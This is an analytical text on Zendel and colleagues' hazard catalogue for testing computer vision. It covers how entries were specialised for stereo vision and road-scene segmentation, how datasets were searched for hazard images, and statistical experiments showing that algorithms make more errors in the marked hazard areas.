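Ignoring history let the experts set aside many hazards that involve time. Assuming perfect synchrony also excluded errors caused by the cameras firing at different times. Suppose one camera fires 5 milliseconds late while a cyclist 10 metres away crosses the view at 10 metres a second. The cyclist moves 5 centimetres during the delay, which is 3.5 pixels at a focal length of 700 pixels. With cameras half a metre apart, the correct disparity is 35 pixels, and the delay changes it to 31.5 or 38.5. The program would put the cyclist at 11.1 or 9.1 metres.

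The greyscale assumption makes most entries on colour irrelevant, though it can make the task harder. A common formula for converting colour to grey adds 30 per cent of the red value, 59 per cent of the green and 11 per cent of the blue. Under this formula, a pure red of 200 and a pure green of 102 both become a grey of 60, so the edge between a red toolbox and a green wall in those colours disappears.

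The experts sorted the entries as follows.

| Judgement | Entries | Share of the 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the task | 552 | 58% |
| Not determinable from the existing test images | 106 | 11% |
| Relevant | 289 | 31% |

An entry was "not determinable" if deciding whether a dataset contained it would have taken background knowledge that the images don't supply. These 106 entries and the 289 make up the 395 that the experts did not rule out, so more than a quarter of the possibly relevant hazards could not be tested for this way.

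The experts made about 20 per cent of the hazard formulations more specific and found the rest specific enough. If the percentage refers to the relevant entries, they reworded roughly 58 and left 231 unchanged. They then divided the entries evenly among themselves, about 48 each, to search the datasets. The authors regarded this work as a proof of concept and advised anyone running a proper stereo evaluation to work out the assumptions again.

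### One entry, several readings

In their later stereo study, Zendel and colleagues pointed out a drawback of leaving most entries in their generic wording. A generic entry has to suit every vision task, so each analyst must decide what it means for the task at hand. Analysts may interpret the same entry quite differently, and nobody notices this when each entry is given to only one person.

Entry 326, for example, applies "Part of" to the size of an object, meaning that one of the object's extents is missing. The consequence is a "degenerated configuration" of the surface, and the hazard is that the algorithm fails because of a degenerate case. One analyst might look for a sheet of paper, which has almost no thickness. Another might accept a wire, or a lorry cut off by the edge of the picture. All of these choices are defensible, so two people who searched the same dataset could report different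 results.

To resolve different interpretations, the group first agrees on one description for each relevant entry, stating as precisely as possible what a test image must contain. Entry 326 is now described as a large, very thin object placed so that exactly one of the two cameras sees only its edge. A tester can stage that with a sheet of plywood. Some of the new descriptions include numbers. For example, the generic entry 803 covers a field of view that is wider than expected, while the stereo version specifies more than 135 degrees.

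The group also removes duplicates, and it revises the list after the analysts first use it. Zendel and colleagues found from experience that this revision was necessary. It cleared up misunderstandings, reduced bias in the labelling and exposed further redundancy. People who agree on a sentence in a meeting may discover that they understood it differently only when they apply it to a particular photograph.

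The new wording did not end all disagreement, and the authors later set some finds aside as unreliable, partly because experts disagreed about them. They do not report how often analysts agreed before and after the rewording, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A team that wants to measure it could have two people label the same pictures independently, but the overall agreement rate can be misleading when a hazard is rarely ticked. Suppose each person ticks 10 pictures out of 100 for a certain hazard, and 5 of the pictures are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 pictures, but on only a third of the 15 that either of them ticked.

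A few of the specialised descriptions also break the rule of stating what the image must contain. Entry 892 describes cameras that have shifted slightly since their calibration, but a tester would normally have to measure that shift. Entry 570 sensibly recommends test sets with disparities of exactly half or a third of a pixel, but nobody can check for these by looking at an image.

Making an entry more precise also narrows it. Once the group has settled on the sheet of plywood, a tick beside entry 326 no longer covers the wire. The generic text covered both but left everyone unsure which was meant. It is therefore useful to keep the original meaning next to the new description, as the full stereo list does.

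### From about 750 entries to 117

Zendel and colleagues filtered the catalogue for stereo vision. They defined the task as calculating disparity maps from two images that obey the epipolar constraint, without using earlier or later frames. The domain was again indoor scenes and outdoor driving scenes. They first excluded most hazards that involve time, which left about 750 generic entries.

They quickly discarded many of these as irrelevant to stereo vision. They discussed the remaining 350 and tried to write a specialised description for each. Some entries were too extreme for the domain, and many produced a description already on the new list. This left 117 specialised entries.

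The full list in Zendel's dissertation makes it possible to count how many came from each location.

| Location | Specialised stereo entries |
|---|---|
| Light Sources | 19 |
| Medium | 10 |
| Object | 25 |
| Objects | 29 |
| Observer – Optomechanics | 25 |
| Observer – Electronics | 9 |
| Algorithm | 0 |

The count for the program itself is zero because a test image must show the hazard, and a picture can show a dirty lens but not a rounding error. A tester who finds an image for all 117 entries has therefore covered six of the model's seven locations, but still has to examine the program's own weaknesses another way.

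Seven of the 117 entries come from guide words for time, six from "Faster" and one from "Before". Most of them stayed on the list because the movement leaves a trace, such as a smear, in a single picture. "Temporal periodic" and "Temporal aperiodic" have no entries on the list, because it takes a series of pictures to see that a lamp flickers.

The decision that an entry is "too extreme" is harder to follow. The list still includes a lens with a crack across the middle of the image (entry 921), a camera placed between two parallel mirrors (719) and a camera that delivers a negative (1261). All three are classed as negative test cases, in which the system should fail in a defined way, for example by marking the affected area as invalid. So an entry outside the system's normal conditions can be removed or kept as a negative test case, and the written procedure gives no rule for choosing. A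 reasonable rule would be to keep whatever could happen to the installed system. A car's camera may well get a cracked lens, and it should report the fault instead of detecting an obstacle that isn't there.

### Two entries in stereo wording

Entries 6 and 482 show what happens to an entry when a group translates it for a task.

| HID | Generic entry | Stereo wording |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mirrors make it look as if there are additional light sources, and the algorithm confuses their positions | A light source and its mirror image are both visible; the critical case is when they lie on the same epipolar line |
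| 482 | An object has both shiny and dull surfaces, and glare overexposes part of the image | A large glare spot on an object's surface hides the same areas in the left and right images |

The epipolar line matters in entry 6 because a stereo program compares only pixels in the same row. The example in the list is a candle on a table with a large mirror directly behind it. Suppose the candle is 2 metres from two level cameras, which are 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels. If the mirror is upright and faces the cameras from half a metre behind the candle, the reflected flame appears 3 metres away.

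If the real flame is 60 centimetres to the right of the left camera's axis, it appears 210 pixels right of centre in the left image and 175 in the right image. The difference, or disparity, is 35 pixels, which correctly gives a distance of 2 metres. But the reflected flame looks much the same and appears 117 pixels right of centre in the right image. If the program matches the real flame in the left image with the reflected one in the right image, it finds a disparity of 93 pixels and reports a flame only 75 centimetres away.

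This can happen only if the flame and its reflection are in the same image row, so in this arrangement the candle flame must be level with the cameras. If the flame is 20 centimetres lower, it appears 70 pixels below the centre of the image and its reflection 47 pixels below, so the program never compares them. A tester who had only the generic entry could photograph a candle and a mirror, mark the entry as covered, and miss the case that matters for stereo vision.

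The full list gives the shared epipolar line as a "critical example" for this entry, whereas the shortened version in the paper includes it in the definition. Someone using the full list could therefore accept any lamp with its reflection. The paper's stricter version is better to follow, for the reason just given.

Entry 7, which also concerns mirrors that seem to add light sources, shows how translating an entry for stereo vision can create a duplicate. In the generic list, the consequence is more complicated shadows, and the hazard is that the program counts too many lamps. A program that only measures distances doesn't count lamps, so the stereo version instead describes a light source and its clear reflection, almost perfectly aligned on the same epipolar line. This repeats the critical case of entry 6, but both entries are still among the 117.

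The generic entry 482 describes an effect in a single image, so its translation had to add how the two images relate. If a glare spot hides the same part of an object in both images, the program has no detail to match there. In entry 481, the hidden parts differ, so where one image shows the wood grain of a table, the other shows plain white. The program may also match the two white spots and measure the distance to the lamp's reflection instead of the table.

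According to the list, the hidden areas differ when the lamp is near both the object and the cameras. The shape of the surface also makes a large difference. If *B* is the distance between the cameras, *Z* the distance to a surface that faces them, and *s* the distance at which the lamp's reflection appears to lie behind that surface, the glare moves across the surface by about

*B* · *s* / (*Z* + *s*)

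between the left and right images. With *B* = 10 centimetres and a flat, polished panel 2 metres away, a lamp 2 metres in front of the panel has its reflection 2 metres behind it, and the glare moves by 5 centimetres. In a polished ball with a radius of 10 centimetres, the reflection lies at most 5 centimetres behind the surface, and the glare moves by about 2 millimetres. To photograph entry 482, a tester should therefore use something strongly curved, and for entry 481 something flat.

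### Why one task gave 289 entries and then 117

The two stereo lists cover much the same task and domain, but one is about two and a half times as long as the other, mainly because the authors counted at different stages. The 289 are generic entries that the experts judged relevant. The 117 are separate descriptions that remained after the authors merged duplicates and removed extreme cases.

It is fairer to compare the 350 entries that the later group discussed with the 395 that the six experts did not rule out. The two sets correspond roughly, because the later group had discarded only what was clearly out of scope. The figures are fairly close, considering that the later group started from an improved version of the catalogue and had already removed most hazards that involve time. There is no sign here of a serious disagreement about what stereo vision involves, although the two groups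 may have kept different entries.

The assumption about colour cannot explain the shorter list, because it would make the list longer. The 117 entries include a rainbow (entry 754) and coloured fringes along edges (955), and there would be less reason to keep these under a strictly greyscale definition. The big reduction came in the last step, when the authors removed two-thirds of the entries (233 of 350).

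Merging entries can change which of two datasets looks better. Suppose dataset A contains 30 hazards from the longer list, all varieties of glare that the shorter list merges into 3. Dataset B contains 20 hazards that remain separate, so it covers more entries than A only after the merge.

| | Share of 289 entries | Share of 117 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 10% | 3% |
| Dataset B | 7% | 17% |

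Dataset B is the more varied of the two, but only the shorter, merged list shows this. A merged list is therefore better for measuring coverage.

### Ten classes for road scenes

*WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) filters the catalogue for segmentation of road scenes. It also starts with a task definition, taken largely from Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images from Germany and Switzerland. The program receives one colour image and must assign one of 28 classes to each pixel. In a second version of the task, instance segmentation, it must also separate individual people and vehicles. The camera faces forward from a vehicle, with roughly the view of a driver or front passenger, and may be outside the vehicle or behind the windscreen.

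WildDash includes scenes from all over the world, so it had to extend definitions written for German cities. A motorised rickshaw, for example, counts as a motorcycle unless its main purpose is transport, in which case it counts as a truck. These definitions also affect the hazards, because an unfamiliar vehicle can count as a difficult case only after someone has decided what the right answer is.

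The researchers then removed most hazards that involve time, since the program's input is a single image, and reworded each relevant entry for the new task. Up to this point they followed the stereo study's method. They then added a step, grouping the reworded entries into ten classes called risk clusters.

The table shows their classes alongside entries from the stereo list that describe similar situations. The match is approximate because the two lists serve different tasks.

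| Class | What it covers | Similar stereo entries |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus and compression artefacts | 305, 904, 1016 |
| Coverage | Different road coverings and changes in the road's appearance | No close match |
| Distortion | Lens distortion, for example from a wide-angle lens | 803, 982 |
| Hood | The bonnet of the camera's own car is in view | 918 |
| Occlusion | Another object or the edge of the image hides part of something | 321, 608 |
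| Overexposure | Overexposed areas, glare and haloes | 45, 125, 482 |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow reduces visibility | 183, 244 |
| Underexposure | Underexposed areas, twilight and night | 0, 651, 1123 |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class | No close match |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops and reflections of the car's interior | 926, 998 |

The two gaps come from the difference between the tasks. A stereo program can measure the distance to an oddly shaped lorry without knowing that it is a lorry, but a segmentation program has to recognise it. Snow on a road makes it harder to tell the road from the pavement, whereas a stereo program needs the snow to have enough texture to match. Somebody who had used the stereo list as a template for road scenes could easily have missed two of the ten classes. Conversely, WildDash has no separate class for the repeating patterns that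 cause problems for stereo programs (entries 457 and 458).

### Grouping by appearance and grouping by cause

Zendel and colleagues would ideally have evaluated each hazard separately, but they say that real recordings don't always include enough pictures of each hazard for a firm conclusion, and that a picture often doesn't show what caused an effect. For example, a car may look blurred because it was moving or because the camera was out of focus.

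The WildDash benchmark has 141 ordinary test images and 15 negative test cases. If the ordinary images were spread evenly over a list as long as the stereo one, each entry would have about 1.2 images, and a failure on a single image could have many explanations. With ten classes, each would have about 14 images, or more if an image can belong to several classes.

Broad classes also save labour. An annotator rates each image "none", "low" or "high" for each of ten classes. At 5 seconds a decision, the roughly 1,800 candidate images assessed this way would take 25 hours. Rating them for 117 entries instead of the classes would take more than 290 hours.

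The value is "high" if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles. A small glare spot counts as high if it hides a pedestrian's head, but low if it falls on empty pavement. The label thus depends on the system's purpose, which the generic catalogue cannot take into account.

The drawback is that the classes don't show the cause, while the catalogue's own grouping does. If a program fails on images with high overexposure, the developer learns that bright areas are a problem but not whether to change the exposure time, the lens or the training images.

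The ten classes are also not consistently based on appearance. Blur and underexposure describe what the image looks like, whereas "hood" and "windscreen" name parts of the car. "Particles" names a cause whose effects vary, since fog makes distant things pale while a few snowflakes leave separate spots. Results within this class were uneven, and there were plans to split it in two. Zendel reprints experiments with the much larger WildDash 2 that still use all ten classes, with "particles" undivided.

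Broad classes don't guarantee enough examples either. In a random sample of 1,061 images from WildDash 2, annotators had marked 468 as high for occlusion and only 4 as high for variations. Objects often hide one another in street scenes, but very unusual vehicles are rare everywhere, so getting more pictures of them requires searching for them deliberately.

A team could keep the causes traceable by labelling each picture with the identifier of the entry it was chosen for. If a program did badly on blur, the developer could use the identifiers to check whether most of the failures came from moving objects (entry 305), a moving camera (904) or poor focus (1016).

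## Finding example images for the entries

An entry describes a situation in words, but a tester needs an image that shows it. The group behind the catalogue has twice searched existing stereo datasets for such images. The second search used different rules and produced different results.

### Pictures that explain and pictures that test

Some of the published pictures are visualisations, which help a reader understand an entry. The 2017 journal paper, which Zendel reprints, has one for each of eight sample entries. One of these entries, 1350, is about incomplete models inside the program, which no test image can show on its own. Visualisations don't need a second view or ground truth, so they are usually no use for testing a stereo program.

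The other pictures are frames from existing datasets that match an entry. Zendel and colleagues printed seven in 2015, and the later stereo study has ten more. No entry appears in more than one of the three sets, so these papers illustrate 25 entries, less than 3 per cent of the 947.

The two searches found images for between 76 and 215 entries, or 8 to 23 per cent of the catalogue, but the exact number cannot be established. The papers print only some of these images. The first search found images for at least 76 entries, because it found that many in a single dataset, and for at most 167, if no entry turned up in two datasets. The second search found images for 48 entries, some of which the first had probably found already.

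The journal paper prints only 23 of the identifiers from the first search, which is too few to work out the overlap. The WildDash images don't help either, because their annotators labelled them with ten broad classes instead of identifiers.

### The first search

The first search started from the 289 entries that six experts had judged relevant to stereo vision, and it covered three datasets. Middlebury 2006 and Middlebury 2014 show indoor still lifes, with ground truth obtained by projecting patterns of light onto the objects. KITTI shows road scenes recorded from a car, with ground truth from a laser scanner.

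Each expert had to mark every assigned entry at least once in each dataset, if it appeared there, by drawing a rough outline around the affected part of the image. The group decided against marking every occurrence because checking all 70,227 pairings of the 289 entries with the 243 image pairs would take almost 100 hours at five seconds each. The number of marks therefore doesn't show how common a hazard is.

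The annotation tool showed the images in random order. If everyone had begun with the first image and stopped at the first match, the early images would have received most of the marks.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Different hazards found | Share of the 289 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

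Zendel and colleagues were not surprised that KITTI led, since it is the largest of the three datasets and its makers had the least control over the scenes. It also has recording faults that count as hazards, such as motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. But size explains only part of the result. Middlebury 2014 has three fewer image pairs than Middlebury 2006 but 23 more hazards, and it has three-quarters as many hazards as KITTI with about an eighth of the images.

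Even KITTI lacks almost three-quarters of the relevant entries. All three datasets lack many of the effects caused by the medium, the sensor or several light sources acting together. Most of the hazards found were cases of overexposure, underexposure, little texture or occlusion. The journal paper lists 19 identifiers for these four effects. That is far fewer than half of the 76 hazards in KITTI alone, so "most" probably refers to the number of marks, unless the list is incomplete.

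The main weakness of this search is that only one expert looked for each entry, so any hazard the expert missed counted as absent.

### The second search

For the stereo study, Zendel and colleagues used the shorter list of 117 reworded entries. They surveyed 28 stereo datasets and chose those that were public, had ground truth and contained at least ten test images. They left out two suitable datasets, Oxford RobotCar and SYNTHIA, because they were too new and too large to process in time.

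| Datasets | What they show | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| HCI Training | Difficult road scenes | 16 |
| Freiburg | Computer-generated road scenes and animation | 16 |
| Sintel | Scenes from an animated film | 16 |
| KITTI 2012 and 2015 | Road scenes | 14 |
| Middlebury, all editions | Indoor still lifes and simple test scenes | 14 |

An analyst first looked through a dataset to get a general impression, noting recurring themes and anything visually difficult, such as lamps in view, large glare spots or mirror-like reflections. The analyst then went through the checklist and tried to find an image for each entry, following these rules:

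- The image must meet every restriction in the entry's description.
- The affected area should be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image.
- Valid ground truth should exist in that area.
- If several images qualify, the analyst prefers one that shows only this hazard. Failing that, the analyst takes the image with the strongest form of the hazard and the largest affected area.

Preferring images with a single hazard makes failures easier to explain. If a program fails on an image with both fog and glare, the tester can't tell which caused the failure. The preference seems to have worked. In the first search, the 57 hazards in Middlebury 2014 came from 17 image pairs, an average of more than three per pair. In the second, the supplement that Zendel reprints has 71 hazard frames for 76 finds, so nearly every find had its own frame.

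Two more analysts joined the five authors, and at least two people examined each dataset. The 76 finds include some entries found in more than one dataset, so they cover 48 different entries, or 41 per cent of the list. The first search also found 76 hazards, but those were all different and all in KITTI. Another 50 entries had no image in any dataset. The remaining 19 are presumably those whose only candidates the group had set aside because the ground truth was missing, the area was too small or the experts disagreed.

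No group of datasets covers more than 14 per cent of the list, but the five groups together cover three times as much. The analysts found 16 entries in the Freiburg set, which has 35,454 images in full, and 14 in the Middlebury editions, which have only 63 images with ground truth. A tester is therefore likely to gain more from combining different datasets than from choosing the biggest.

The comparison is a little unfair to Freiburg, because the analysts skipped its scenes of flying objects, which they considered too chaotic to assess in a reasonable time. They could also examine 63 image pairs much more closely than thousands of frames, so they may have overlooked a hazard that seems absent from a large dataset.

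### Why KITTI went from 76 hazards to 14

For the second search, the group used both KITTI sets, which gave it 394 image pairs with ground truth instead of 194. But it found only 14 entries there, because it had changed both the list and the rules.

Much of the drop comes from the shorter list. The first search found 76 of 289 entries in KITTI, or 26 per cent, and the same share of 117 would be about 31. On this rough estimate, merging and removing entries reduced the count from 76 to 31, and the stricter rules reduced it from 31 to 14.

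The requirement for ground truth particularly limits the use of KITTI. In the first search, valid ground truth covered 45.7 per cent of KITTI's pixels and only 37.4 per cent of those within the hazard outlines, compared with 96.9 and 91.2 per cent for Middlebury 2014. Many hazards also disturb the laser scanner, so a photograph of a shiny car may show the hazard clearly but be unusable because there is no correct distance to compare with the program's output.

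The minimum area excludes many distant objects. A KITTI image measures about 1242 × 375 pixels, so 1/64 of it is 7,277 pixels, or a square about 85 pixels wide. At a focal length of 700 pixels, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers that much of the image only if it is within about 13 metres.

The new descriptions were also harder to match. For example, the first search found an example of entry 479 as a cause of overexposure, but the second found no image in any dataset that fitted the entry's stereo wording. Two people also now had to agree on each match.

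The authors don't report how many candidates each rule removed, so we can't tell which one mattered most. The change in rules also shows how much a dataset's apparent quality depends on the method. KITTI was well ahead of both Middlebury sets under the first rules, but the KITTI and Middlebury groups were level under the second.

### Thirty-two missing situations

Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the missing situations as suggestions for designers of new datasets. Half are border cases, at the edge of what the system must handle, where it should still produce a meaningful result. The other half are negative test cases, where they expect the system to fail in a defined way. They left out positive test cases, which show normal conditions, because these are usually easy to define.

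Two of the border cases are:

- **Entry 310.** Two objects of different sizes look identical because the larger one is further away. They lie on the same epipolar line, so the program may match one with the other.
- **Entry 754.** The scene contains a prominent rainbow, for example in mist with a strong light behind the cameras. Each camera sees the bow at the same angle from the direction of the light. In two parallel cameras it therefore has a disparity of zero, and the program may place it infinitely far away even if the mist is only a few metres off.

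Two of the negative test cases are:

- **Entry 695.** A large concave mirror shows a clear upside-down copy of part of the scene. If the mirror has a focal length of 50 centimetres and a bookcase stands 3 metres from it, the image of the bookcase forms 60 centimetres in front of the glass. A stereo program may report a solid object there.
- **Entry 790.** The left and right images are the same although the scene is varied. Every disparity is then zero, so a program that trusts its input would conclude that everything is infinitely far away. It should report a fault.

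The dividing line depends on the application, since not every system has to work in snow or with a very wide field of view. The authors assumed a broad domain of indoor rooms and streets in bad weather, and expected a lot from the algorithm. Even so, some of their choices are puzzling. Dried mud on one of the two lenses is a negative test case (entry 916), but considerable dirt on both lenses, distributed differently on each, is a border case (entry 926), although one would expect it to be at least as hard. A tester should therefore decide what the system ought to do for each entry instead of copying the published label.

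Half of the 32 situations concern the camera, although the camera accounts for only 34 of the 117 entries on the stereo list. Among the negative test cases, the share is 12 out of 16. This is understandable, because people who record a dataset clean the lenses, focus the cameras and throw away spoiled pictures. Their care makes the dataset better for ranking algorithms but leaves testers without images of faults that occur in use. But the 32 are only a selection from the 50 missing entries, so the proportion may differ in the full set.

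### Using an entry to make a new picture

In the last step of the journal paper's guideline, the tester records which images satisfy each identifier and creates a new test case for any entry that has none. For the new test case, the entry serves as an informal specification of the picture's content, and the tester chooses the objects, distances and lighting.

The generic meaning of entry 310, for example, is only that an object is larger than expected, which could describe almost anything. The stereo description is much closer to an instruction, because it requires two very similar objects of different sizes that lie on the same epipolar line and appear equally large. A tester could use two plain balls, one 20 centimetres wide at 2 metres and the other 40 centimetres wide at 4 metres. With a focal length of 700 pixels, both appear 70 pixels wide.

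The tester can place the balls' centres level with the cameras so that the balls appear in the same image rows. The balls should be side by side in the picture so that neither hides the other. In a 640 × 480 image, the minimum area of 1/64 is 4,800 pixels, and the two balls together cover about 7,700, which is enough. The tester then measures the real distances to obtain the ground truth. To follow the advice about increasing difficulty, a series could start with balls of different colours and end with identical ones.

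Some missing situations don't require a new photograph. According to the full stereo list, entry 790 is easy to produce by supplying the same image twice. For entry 1261, in which one camera delivers a negative, the tester can replace every grey value *g* in one image with 255 − *g*. For entry 1094, in which one camera is out of focus, the tester can blur one image. In the last two cases, the original ground-truth distances remain correct because the scene hasn't changed.

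Edited images are less convincing than real ones because a real fault may have side effects that the edit leaves out. The first WildDash dataset included a few frames with artificial lens distortion. The researchers chose not to add any to WildDash 2, to keep the images real, so that dataset has hardly any strong distortion.

### Programs that preselect frames

Finding hazards by eye is slow, so a tester may want a program to suggest where to look. One option is to run an existing algorithm on a dataset and inspect the frames with the worst results. Zendel and colleagues warn that this can bias the selection strongly towards the error measure used and carry over redundancies already in the data. This method also requires ground truth, which raw recordings don't have.

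The WildDash 2 paper from 2022, which Zendel reprints, describes another approach, in which the researchers trained ten prototype classifiers, one for each hazard class used for road scenes. Each classifier rates its hazard in a single frame as none, low or high. The researchers adapted a standard neural network that had already learned from other images, trained it on 80 per cent of the frames and checked the results on the rest.

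The accuracies range from 53 per cent for blur to 94.4 per cent for variations (unusual vehicles or clothing). The second figure is misleading because 997 of the 1,061 frames in the check had no such variation, so a program that always output "none" would have scored 94.0 per cent. The classifier recognised none of the four frames that people had rated high.

The result for overexposure is more useful. The classifier rated 56 frames as high, and people had given 41 of these the same rating. People had rated only 90 of the 1,061 frames as high, so someone browsing at random would have to look at about 480 frames to find 41. The classifier reduces the work by a factor of almost nine, close to the researchers' estimate of about ten for six of the classes (road coverage, bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, windscreen and underexposure).

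That estimate is harder to reproduce for occlusion. Occlusion is common in these frames, and random browsing finds it 44 per cent of the time. The classifier's choices were right 68 per cent of the time, which reduces the work by a factor of only about 1.5. The reduction may well be greater in ordinary video, because the researchers chose the WildDash 2 frames partly for their hazards. Using only a classifier's most confident ratings should also help.

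The overexposure classifier missed 49 of the 90 frames with a high rating. Losing half of the suitable frames is tolerable with plenty of video, but the missed ones may be the least typical, so a tester who relied on the classifier could end up with many pictures of low sun and none of a snowfield. The researchers consider 5,000 frames too few for reliable detection in arbitrary driving scenes, and propose the classifiers only for a first round of labelling. Since the classifiers detect only the ten broad classes, a person still has to decide which catalogue entry, if any, a suggested frame satisfies.

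## Checking that the catalogued hazards are hard for algorithms

Zendel and colleagues checked whether the catalogued hazards cause errors, twice on stereo algorithms and once on networks that segment road scenes. Each time, they compared the errors an algorithm made where experts had marked a hazard to the errors it made elsewhere.

### The mask experiment

The first test used the outlines that six experts had drawn around hazards in the Middlebury 2006, Middlebury 2014 and KITTI datasets. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted the errors within four kinds of area, which they called masks.

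| Mask | Area scored | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | The expert's outline | The area under test |
| Box | A box with the same centre and size as the outline | Shows whether the exact outline matters |
| Rand | A box of that size at a random place in the same image | Shows whether small areas, or images chosen for their hazards, have more errors anyway |
| All | Every image in the dataset, without a strip at the left edge | Gives the algorithm's normal error rate |

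The "all" mask leaves out the strip because the right-hand camera can't see that part of the scene, so no correct match exists there.

The random boxes are the most important control. If the experts had simply picked cluttered images, random boxes in those images would also have high error rates. The journal version, which Zendel reprints, uses 100 random boxes for each outline so that one unlucky position cannot distort the result.

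A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 2 pixels. For an object 10 metres away with a disparity of 35 pixels, this tolerates an error of about 60 centimetres. The limit is generous because the aim was to check whether the algorithm had found the right match at all. Pixels without ground truth are ignored, but a pixel counts as wrong if the algorithm gives no result for it.

That last rule puts three of the algorithms at a disadvantage because they filter out results where the image has too little texture. On a blank wall, such an algorithm may report nothing, which is safer than guessing a distance but scores just as badly. Part of the measured difficulty may therefore come from the filter working as intended.

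### How much higher the error rates were

This table shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole images, for each algorithm and dataset. The first number in each cell comes from the 2015 paper and the second from the 2017 journal version. The year after each algorithm's name is the year of the publication that the papers cite for it.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
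|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (1998) | 1.61 / 1.47 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 1.17 / 1.17 |
| Semi-global block matching (2008) | 1.95 / 1.95 | 1.67 / 1.67 | 1.84 / 1.86 |
| Census block matching (2010) | 1.83 / 1.89 | 1.58 / 1.58 | 1.68 / 1.69 |
| Cost-volume filtering (2011) | 1.60 / 1.55 | 1.76 / 1.76 | 1.29 / 1.28 |
| PatchMatch (2011) | 1.49 / 1.49 | 1.65 / 1.65 | 2.23 / 2.31 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation (2014) | 1.15 / 1.15 | 1.97 / 1.97 | 1.05 / 1.07 |

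In both versions, all 18 ratios are above 1 and their average is 1.61. The largest change is for the oldest algorithm on Middlebury 2006, and the journal paper doesn't explain it.

The ratio of 2.23 for PatchMatch on KITTI means that the algorithm's error rate is 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in whole images. If it got 10 per cent of the pixels wrong in whole images, it would get 22.3 per cent wrong inside the outlines, so an outline with 3,000 usable pixels would contain 669 errors instead of the expected 300. The 10 per cent is invented, because the papers show the underlying error rates only in a chart.

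A low ratio doesn't mean an algorithm is robust. A program that gets 40 per cent of all pixels wrong can't have a ratio above 2.5, because it can't get more than 100 per cent wrong in the hazard areas. A program that gets 5 per cent wrong overall could have a ratio of 3 and still get only 15 per cent wrong in the hazard areas, which is less than the first program's overall error rate. The paper reports that the newer algorithms generally had lower error rates and a smaller absolute gap between hazard areas and whole images.

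The comparison probably understates the effect of the hazards. The experts only had to mark each hazard once per dataset, so the whole images also contain glare spots and blank walls that nobody outlined. These raise the normal error rate and bring the ratio closer to 1.

KITTI has both the lowest and the highest ratio in the table. The paper calls the KITTI results erratic and attributes this to gaps in the ground truth, which are even larger inside the outlines. The pixels that do have ground truth may be the easier part of each hazard, so the ratios for KITTI are less reliable than those for the other two datasets.

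### Could the differences be chance?

The journal version adds a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two masks image by image. The test ranks the differences in error rate by size, ignoring their direction, then gives each rank a plus or minus sign according to which mask had more errors, and adds up the signed ranks.

For example, suppose the error rate is higher in the hazard area than in the random box by 9, 6 and 4 percentage points in three images, and lower by 2 in a fourth. Ordered by size, the differences 2, 4, 6 and 9 get ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank of the negative difference is subtracted, so *W* = 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 8, out of a possible 10. If the masks made no difference, the positive and negative ranks would tend to cancel and *W* would be near zero.

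With *N* images that show a difference, the test divides *W* by its expected spread:

*z* = *W* / √(*N*(*N* + 1)(2*N* + 1) / 6).

This works for more than about nine images. If the two masks were equally hard, *z* would lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 per cent of the time, which is the usual threshold for significance. The test does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and it allowed the three datasets to be pooled.

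The table gives the *z* values that Zendel reprints, with the signs set so that a positive value means more errors in the area named first.

| Algorithm | Outline / whole image | Outline / random box | Box / random box | Outline / box | Whole image / random box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 4.79 | 4.40 | 3.55 | 4.54 | −0.46 |
| Semi-global block matching | 4.89 | 4.16 | 4.15 | 2.74 | 0.33 |
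| Census block matching | 5.95 | 4.98 | 4.70 | 3.22 | −0.08 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 2.19 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| PatchMatch | 4.03 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| All six together | 9.64 | 8.53 | 8.23 | 4.89 | 1.10 |

The last column contains no significant value, so there is no sign that small boxes or the choice of images inflated the error rates. This removes the simplest alternative explanations. (The authors' text dismisses the effect of patch size with the words "rand vs. box", but the table shows a strong difference between those two masks. They must have meant random boxes and whole images.)

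For five of the six algorithms, the hazard areas were significantly harder than both the whole image and the random boxes. Cross-scale cost aggregation, which combines matches found at several image resolutions, showed the same tendency but did not reach significance in any comparison, even though it had the highest ratio of the six on Middlebury 2014. The test weights every image equally, and 62 of the 98 images with hazards come from KITTI, where this algorithm's ratio was close to 1. KITTI, the dataset with the poorest ground truth, therefore had the most influence on the result.

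The exact outline made a significant difference only for the three older algorithms. These are also the three with the texture filter, so the difference probably arises because the outlines follow the blank areas where the filter discards results, while the boxes include some of the textured surroundings. The authors conclude that a box can often replace an outline, which takes longer to draw. This seems reasonable, since the boxes alone were enough to separate hazard areas from random ones.

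The values in the bottom row are inflated because they count the six algorithms' results on one image as six separate observations. If a mirror confuses all six, that is closer to one piece of evidence than six. In the extreme case where all six always behaved alike, the correct value would be 9.64 / √6, or about 3.9. This is still well above 1.96, so the main result holds.

### What the outlines leave untested

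Zendel writes in the dissertation's abstract that the significant drop in performance "proves the value of this approach". The experiment shows that the areas experts marked using the catalogue coincide with errors, but not that the experts needed the catalogue to find them. People who have worked with stereo vision for years know that mirrors and blank walls cause trouble, and might have marked much the same areas without it. Measuring what the catalogue adds would require a second group of experts to mark difficult areas in the same images from experience alone.

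The random boxes are also a slightly unfair comparison. In a driving scene, a random box may land on open road, while the outline surrounds a glare spot on a car. Cars have edges where the distance changes abruptly, and stereo programs make errors there even without glare. Comparing a shiny car with a matt one would better isolate the effect of glare.

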